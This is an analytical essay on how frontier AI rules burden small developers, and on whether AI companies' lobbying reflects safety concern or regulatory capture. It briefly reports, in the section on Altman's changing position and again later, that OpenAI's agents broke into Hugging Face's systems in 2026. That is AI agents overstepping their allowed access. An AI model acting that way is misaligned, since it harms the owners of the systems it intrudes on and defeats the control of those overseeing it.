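California's exemption for smaller developers is partial. A developer above the computation threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. These duties should cost far less than $10 million a year.

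California set its revenue threshold through two rounds of amendments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to meet opponents' concerns. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the 2026 amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold.

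Revenue is an odd measure of whether a company can afford to comply. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California's law would impose only the lighter duties on it, though it could easily pay for the full ones.

Developers often keep their training computation secret, so any list of covered companies involves some guesswork. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are very probably above both state thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶, and notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*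 (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, a French company much smaller than the other four, among the developers whose models the EU rules cover. Inflection, a start-up, had already crossed 10²⁵ in 2023 with its model Inflection-2.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Computing gets cheaper as chips improve, so smaller firms can gradually afford training runs that cross a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a developer rents chips for $2 an hour, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years and less than $9 million after eight. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply.

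Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. One company may release several of these models, so the number of companies affected could be smaller. Still, a law that used this threshold to target frontier models would by 2030 also cover many models well behind the frontier.

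The drift is further along in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The change needs no new legislation, so the delay is a small example of officials leaving a rule alone even when it is fairly easy to change.

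A revenue threshold protects small developers from the heavier duties as a fixed compute threshold comes to cover more of them. A start-up that crosses 10²⁶ operations in 2030 would have only the lighter duties in California, but one that crosses 10²⁵ in Europe would have all the duties unless it persuaded the Commission otherwise. Inflation also lowers the real value of a revenue threshold, though this happens more slowly. At 3 percent inflation a year, California's $500 million threshold would be worth about $330 million in 2026 dollars by 2040. California's yearly review of its definitions could correct both problems if the legislature acts on it.

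Computation thresholds can also miss important models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers partly by using more computation when responding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

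### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore choose whom to regulate based on the company, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

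Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training computation is hard to count, because a law would have to specify whether it includes failed runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Developers could exploit the uncertainty to stay just under the threshold, and officials would then have to investigate how they train their models. Some dangers also come from the company rather than any one model. For example, a developer might fail to vet an employee who steals a powerful training method for a foreign government. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, in which a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later.

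A high spending threshold appeals to smaller developers because it clearly exempts them. Legislators can also track what companies spend more easily than how they train their models. And a spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which a revenue threshold would miss.

The obvious way to avoid such a law is to divide spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for many purposes, and because there are so few frontier firms that evasion would be easy to spot.

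A more serious weakness is that dangerous models may become cheap. If a company with 30 employees could spend $20 million to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law that covers only companies spending $1 billion would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, although they think the largest developers would still need special rules. California's SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. New York's original law did cover some cheaper models, because it applied to distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's output to give them similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended definition relies on the 10²⁶ line alone, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance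 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Exempting small firms works well only while dangerous models are expensive to build. Once small firms can afford to build them, legislators must either impose compliance costs on those firms or leave a known danger unregulated. The objection that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms would then be stronger, but so would the case for regulating them.

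### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best evidence of how a broad technology law affects small firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU and offers small firms only narrow relief.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. One week afterwards, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most in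 relative share. The overall changes faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run. The loss matters even though most apps attract few users, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and if half as many appear, some future successes will be missing. The study's main weakness is that it relies largely on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other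 changes in the app store could explain part of the fall. It also didn't try to measure the value of better privacy.

These results support the fixed-cost argument against a law that covers everyone, such as a licensing regime with no exemption for small firms. They apply poorly to the American state laws. A solo app developer had to comply with the GDPR but would have no duties under SB 53 unless she trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act falls in between, because it has no revenue threshold but sets a high computation threshold for its heaviest duties.

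The study of websites raises one concern that an exemption wouldn't remove. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, so a small supplier could lose business however well it complied. Hospitals and banks might likewise choose a large developer's AI model over an exempt start-up's because the law requires the large developer to have an audit. The exemption would save the start-up money but leave it without the certificate its customers want. Letting small developers opt in to audits would help, but those that did would have to pay the fixed cost.

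### How the cost varies by type of rule

The costs of disclosure are mostly fixed, but they are low. Most frontier companies already publish safety plans, so a disclosure law adds little to what they spend. A small developer would have to write its first plan. If the staff time for that cost $200,000 a year, it would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million.

Audits cost more, and although a larger company pays more for one, a smaller company pays more relative to its size. An auditor has to learn how any developer works before checking anything, and the checking then takes longer at a developer with many models and thousands of employees. A Townhall column against Anthropic, most of which its author says was written by Anthropic's own model, objects to audits, and that objection would be fair if every developer had to be audited. But Illinois requires audits only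 of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Licensing is probably the hardest kind of rule for small developers, because they have to wait as well as pay. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million a month on staff and computing, and an agency takes six months to approve its first model. The start-up spends $30 million in that time before it can sell anything. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

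A licensing law could exempt small firms, but one prominent proposal does not. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which every AI company would need a charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework is stricter with large companies and would stop them from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, so it might weaken incumbents while still discouraging newcomers.

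Liability costs vary most closely with a developer's size, since a model that more people use will usually cause more harm. If a developer pays damages equal to 0.1 percent of its revenue, the $50 billion company pays $50 million and the $50 million company pays $50,000. The Townhall column argues for liability over audits for this reason. But legal defence has a large fixed cost, and a single lawsuit might cost a start-up $3 million even if it wins. Liability also becomes a weak deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A start-up with $20 million in assets that causes a $1 billion disaster can pay only 2 percent of the damages. Compulsory insurance would help cover the rest, but it would also bring back some of the cost that keeps small firms out.

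Penalties can also be fixed or vary with a company's size. Illinois limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, gives a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

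### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Whatever their size, these developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded and usually can't see what people do with them. Ball points out that users can also remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing. An open-weight developer therefore couldn't fulfil a duty to monitor use or keep safeguards working, and a law that imposed either duty would in effect ban open release.

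Most disclosure duties are no harder for open-weight developers to meet than for others. They can publish a safety plan and test results, though they may never hear about incidents involving other people's copies. An auditor can examine an open model before release but can't vouch for later altered versions. Under licensing, if an official had to be sure that nobody could misuse a model, they might never approve an open one. The burden of liability rules would depend on whether courts held developers responsible for what other people did after removing a model's safeguards.

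The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for officials, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission could order a systemic-risk model withdrawn, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

A size exemption may not protect start-ups that build on open-weight models, because some developers of those models are very large. According to the Townhall column, federal approval would hurt Meta more than any other competitor, and Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. If a rule led Meta to stop publishing weights, it could sell access to its models instead. Start-ups that had built products on the free versions would then have to pay a supplier or rely on older models, even if the rule exempted them.

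Governments may still have reason to restrict open release of the most capable models. Developers can't control how others use a model once it is openly released, which makes the rules hard to follow but also makes a dangerous model harder to contain. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but he said this could change with later models. If it did, a rule that prevented open release might be justified despite the harm to small firms.

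### Companies that build on other developers' models

Supporters of frontier rules can reply that compliance costs are trivial next to training costs. For a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run, another $10 million adds 1 percent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that if current trends continue, the largest models will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and $10 million would then be less than a hundredth of 1 percent. A newcomer that can't raise another $10 million couldn't build such a model anyway. For developers that compete at the frontier, this reply is a convincing defense of disclosure and audit requirements. It is less convincing for licensing, because a delay might cost far more than the paperwork.

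However, most AI companies never attempt a billion-dollar training run. A company with $20 million in revenue might adapt another developer's model to help hospitals write patient records, spending $1 million on additional training. A $10 million compliance cost would equal half its revenue, even though it would be only 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

Whether this company has to pay depends on how the law defines a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York. California counts only those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The hospital company is exempt in both states.

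In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects very few companies to reach that level, but one that does so with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. At the computing prices assumed earlier, a third of 10²⁵ operations costs less than $5 million. The hospital company, which spends $1 million on training, stays below that level, but a better-funded start-up might not, and more companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper.

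The hospital company might also pay indirectly if its supplier passes on the cost of compliance. A supplier with $50 billion in revenue could recover $10 million by raising its prices 0.02 percent. If the hospital company spends $5 million a year on access to the model, it would pay an extra $1,000.

Rules on the use of AI would affect small companies much more than frontier rules would. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to services such as healthcare or banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision broadly enough to cover minor steps towards one, perhaps even an algorithm that determines who sees a job advertisement. Such a law would apply to many more companies than a frontier law does, including some that have never trained a model. Someone who opposes frontier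 rules to protect small companies should therefore be at least as worried about rules on use.

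## What AI companies have sought from governments

A rule can protect large developers even if they never asked for it. David Sacks and other critics go further, saying that at least one developer, Anthropic, is deliberately seeking such protection. But most documented industry lobbying has pushed for fewer or weaker AI rules.

### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for the fullest study of industry influence on American AI policy. They found experts through employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people in American civil society, and four people at European and British organisations.

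The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would cost America the AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
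| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling a committee that writes standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

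Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that developers weren't trying to do this because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. The other, an economist, thought the idea didn't apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

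Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened or is inevitable.

The sample was small and not random, and it left out the people who could have explained the companies' reasons. The researchers set out to study harmful influence, so they did not ask where industry had improved a policy. Their counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. One reason for doubting that companies wanted barriers no longer holds, because frontier developers now have large revenues to protect. The finding about competition therefore deserves less weight today than it did in 2024.

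### Lobbying and campaign money

According to a count by other researchers that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them. In the same year, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry.

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3.1 million over the same period. Meta reported more than $26 million in 2025, although that covers every subject it lobbies on. It is hard to tell from these disclosures whether the companies supported or opposed regulation, because American law requires them to name the bills they lobby on but not the side they take. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said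 that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that large companies may have the most say in what the associations do.

Campaign spending is clearer evidence of what the industry wants from governments. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The committee wants one national framework to replace state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put about $65 million into its own committees for state elections.

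On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. Even $75 million would have been only about two-fifths of the $190 million that Leading the Future and Meta had assembled. These sums date from early 2026, before most of that year's campaigning, and the bigger spenders did not obviously do better in the November elections.

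Companies can also try to influence agencies through public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used software to extract the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least through public comments. But a company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a public comment, and the number of citations in a comment does not show whether the agency followed it.

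### Positions on particular laws

Companies' positions on specific bills are more informative than their general statements about regulation, because a bill that may pass could cost them something.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should handle the risks of frontier AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. In July, Anthropic asked for changes, including removing a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that hoped to capture an agency would be unlikely to ask legislators to remove it, though Anthropic's requests would also have made the law less restrictive for Anthropic.

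Companies split again over SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not openly oppose it, but asked the governor to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the EU. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so it gave up little by supporting it. Its endorsement is consistent with the former staffer's suggestion that companies like to see their own practices written into law. It is equally consistent with what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a few months earlier, that he wanted a disclosure law because companies might stop disclosing voluntarily as their models became more powerful.

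Amodei gave that reason while opposing a ban on state AI laws. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate took it up in June. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei wanted a federal disclosure standard instead, and warned that a ban without one would leave both the states and the federal government unable to act. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

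In Europe, AI companies mostly pressed for lighter rules. In 2022 OpenAI urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that TIME published in 2023. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. After the EU's AI Act became law, the Commission published a voluntary code that developers could follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

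Across these cases, companies mostly tried to stop, narrow or displace binding rules. The main exception is Anthropic, which has backed bills that other large developers fought. Stigler's theory that an industry seeks regulation for its own benefit has therefore so far described the AI industry as a whole poorly, though it could still describe one company.

### Altman's changing position

The accusation that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit began with OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Critics saw a market leader seeking protection from competition. But Altman also told the senators that the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source developers.

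Two years later, his position had changed considerably. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

He changed his position again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

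Altman's change of mind in 2025 is puzzling if he had wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors, because by then the company was larger and had more to protect. It is also puzzling if he sincerely believed in 2023 that the technology needed licensing, because the technology had since grown stronger. He may have come to expect that a licensing agency would be slow. His positions also suited the politics of the time, since the Biden administration was open to regulation in 2023 and the Trump administration was hostile to it in 2025.

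In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for a federal AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework specified how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds, or who would assess the models. Congress could quickly enact the provisions displacing state law and leave the rest unfinished, in which case states would lose their rules before the federal system worked.

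### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and argued that its lobbying in the states was hurting start-ups. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and longtime critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, has made a narrower charge. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he and others claim that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win rules that would mostly hurt developers of open models.

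Amodei answered that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly stressed the need to spare young companies not working at the frontier. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, he wrote that the "least responsible players" argue most strongly against regulation.

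His point about start-ups is a good reply to Sacks but a weaker one to LeCun. Start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models are its customers, but companies that give away strong open models compete with it, and some of them are too large to qualify for a size exemption.

Anthropic mostly supported disclosure laws until June 2026, when it began asking for stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI was moving too fast for slow political institutions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wanted qualified outside bodies to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to the way aviation regulators inspect aircraft. He said the risks had earlier been too unclear for precise rules, but that Claude Mythos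 Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had changed that.

The proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted officials to review these criteria at least once a year.

In August 2026, Sacks attacked a related idea for an industry-backed standards body, which he said Amodei supported, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In the remarks, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he argued that models would wait in line for their tests, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture". He also called the idea a repackaging of what Amodei had always wanted. That claim has some basis, because Amodei had recommended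 a testing and auditing regime to the Senate as early as 2023. But Amodei would also be likely to hold the same views for three years if he sincerely believed them.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led people to accuse the company of hype and regulatory capture.

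Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. The second step could break American competition law, so Amodei asked the government to help, potentially with antitrust waivers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

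Altman and Musk said they agreed, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. In a reply that Townhall quotes, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also disputed the independence of METR, an evaluation organisation that Amodei had named. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that slowing down would benefit established companies at the expense of newcomers.

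The cartel charge rests on sound economics. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year trying to outdo each other. If both cut this to $15 billion, each saves $5 billion and neither loses customers to the other. If only one cuts, it saves $5 billion but might lose $8 billion in sales. Both would therefore like an agreement to cut spending, which in most industries would hurt customers because products would improve more slowly.

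A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for an agreement, because it couldn't afford to slow down alone either. The request for antitrust help therefore reveals little about Amodei's motive. The agreement's terms would reveal more. A limit on how fast capabilities grow might improve safety, but limits on prices, hiring or which customers each company serves would not.

Other critics thought the essay proposed too small a role for government. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggested that Amodei might be trying to pre-empt regulation as pressure for it grew, and objected to letting an industry-run body decide how much risk society should accept. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's IPO to a plan that fell far short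 of what the danger required.

### The November principles

Anthropic went public in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei published a second part to his essay, with five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before starting to train it or use it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
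2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or bodies it licensed would test models. Officials could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. **A waiting period.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait.
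5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

Amodei also took positions on two questions his critics had raised. In September the Townhall column had pointed out that his essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. He now wrote that existing civil liability should remain, and that a company that followed every AI rule should still pay for harm caused by its carelessness. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas.

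Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

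Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addressed how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules aimed only at developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut everyone else out. The first criticism is better, because companies would pay a great deal to influence an official who can block a $10 billion product. Amodei's plan therefore increases the incentive for capture, even if he has no wish to capture anyone.

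The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to hold back competitors. The company with the best model would lose the most by having to leave it idle, and Anthropic relies heavily on its own models to write its code. A rival a few months behind could use the time to catch up. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, a follower might not have to wait at all. The rule would then narrow the leader's advantage, although it could still keep a much faster newcomer from overtaking the leading group.

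### Safety as a way to avoid oversight

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use the language and techniques of safety to escape regulation, the reverse of the usual accusation that they seek regulation to entrench themselves. They describe two ways companies do this.

The first is avoiding existing law. A company might train a model on users' phones without gathering their data in one place, or train it on artificial data, and present this as a gain for privacy. Either technique may also put the company's activities outside privacy rules written for ordinary data collection.

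The second is changing what regulators ask for. When companies develop their own safety tests, alignment methods and open model releases, officials may come to see these as the natural way to govern AI and shift their attention to voluntary standards that companies control. Tran and colleagues cite the paper as an account of how technical claims about safety can redirect oversight in the companies' favour. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised a similar worry in 2024, that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for later regulation.

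Yew and Judge show how companies could use safety practices to avoid legal duties, but not how often they do. A privacy technique that reduces a company's legal duties can also protect people. A voluntary practice can become a legal requirement, as when California began to require the kind of safety plan that leading developers already published. Their argument is strongest where a company offers a voluntary practice as a substitute for a legal duty. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it asked California to accept commitments it had made elsewhere, although some of those commitments were to the EU and help show compliance with binding law.

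The second Amodei essay doesn't fit the regulatory capture account well, because in it he asks for binding tests and a power to stop his own company's training runs. Still, a company gives up nothing by asking for a strict law if Congress is unlikely to pass it, and the president would oppose most of his principles.

### Sincere concern or pursuit of advantage

Commentators who have read the same essays disagree about Amodei's motives. The newsletter writer saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that he is protecting his market position and believes he is motivated by a genuine sense of obligation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) assumes that people act on their interests and sees Anthropic's interests throughout his plan. Neither can know his motives, but the two explanations predict different behaviour.

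| What to observe | If the concern is sincere | If the company seeks advantage | Anthropic's record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs it bears alone | It accepts some even if rivals do not | It acts only when rivals must too | Delayed a training run by at least six weeks |
| Small developers | It wants them exempt while their models are safe | It wants them covered | Proposed high revenue and spending thresholds |
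| Open models | It wants limits only in proportion to danger | It wants limits whatever the tests show | Little to go on |
| Liability | It accepts liability as well as audits | It offers audits in exchange for immunity | Would keep existing liability |
| Private lobbying | It matches public statements | It is softer, or aims at rivals | Mostly unknown |
| New evidence of safety | It accepts looser rules | It defends the old ones | Not yet tested |

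Anthropic does fairly well on the rows where there is evidence, but each item also has a less flattering explanation. The training delay lets it better protect its model's weights, which are among its most valuable property. Exempting small developers does it no harm if none of them is about to threaten its position. A reputation for caution might also benefit a company that had just sold shares to the public. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day of the second essay, though one day's movement in a newly listed share is very weak evidence.

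Opposition to a ban on state laws is even harder to interpret. A company worried about catastrophe would want states to be able to act, but a company seeking an advantage might too, because a large legal department can handle fifty different laws more easily than a small one.

Dario Amodei's work before Anthropic existed offers some evidence about his motives. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that he was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. The column treats this as a false alarm, and GPT-2 did prove harmless by later standards. But OpenAI then had little market to defend, so the episode is evidence of poor calibration rather than of a commercial plan.

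The motives may also be mixed. An executive can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and, without noticing, prefer the remedies that suit his company. The most useful evidence would be what he supports when safety and his company's interests call for different policies. For Anthropic, such a case could involve a bill that reduced catastrophic risk but gave its main competitors an advantage, or an open model that passed every safety test but took away its customers. Neither case has clearly arisen.

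The same tests apply to companies on the other side. A developer that opposes state laws because it sincerely wants one national standard should work as hard on the content of that standard as on overriding the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's reading of OpenAI's framework suggests that OpenAI had not yet done so in June 2026.

### What a motive can show

Even if someone proved that Anthropic supported audits only to hurt its rivals, audits might still prevent disasters, and the public would then be better off with them. DuPont, once the world's largest maker of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in 1986, when it was well placed to gain by selling substitutes. The treaty that followed, the Montreal Protocol, is still among the most successful environmental agreements, because the chemicals really were destroying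 ozone. A rule can also be bad even when the people who designed it were sincere.

A company's motives matter when the public has to take its word for something. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If a company that would profit from regulation would call the model dangerous 95 percent of the time when it is and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise her estimate only to about 51 percent. If a disinterested scientist would give the same warning 80 percent of the time when the model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise her estimate to 80 percent.

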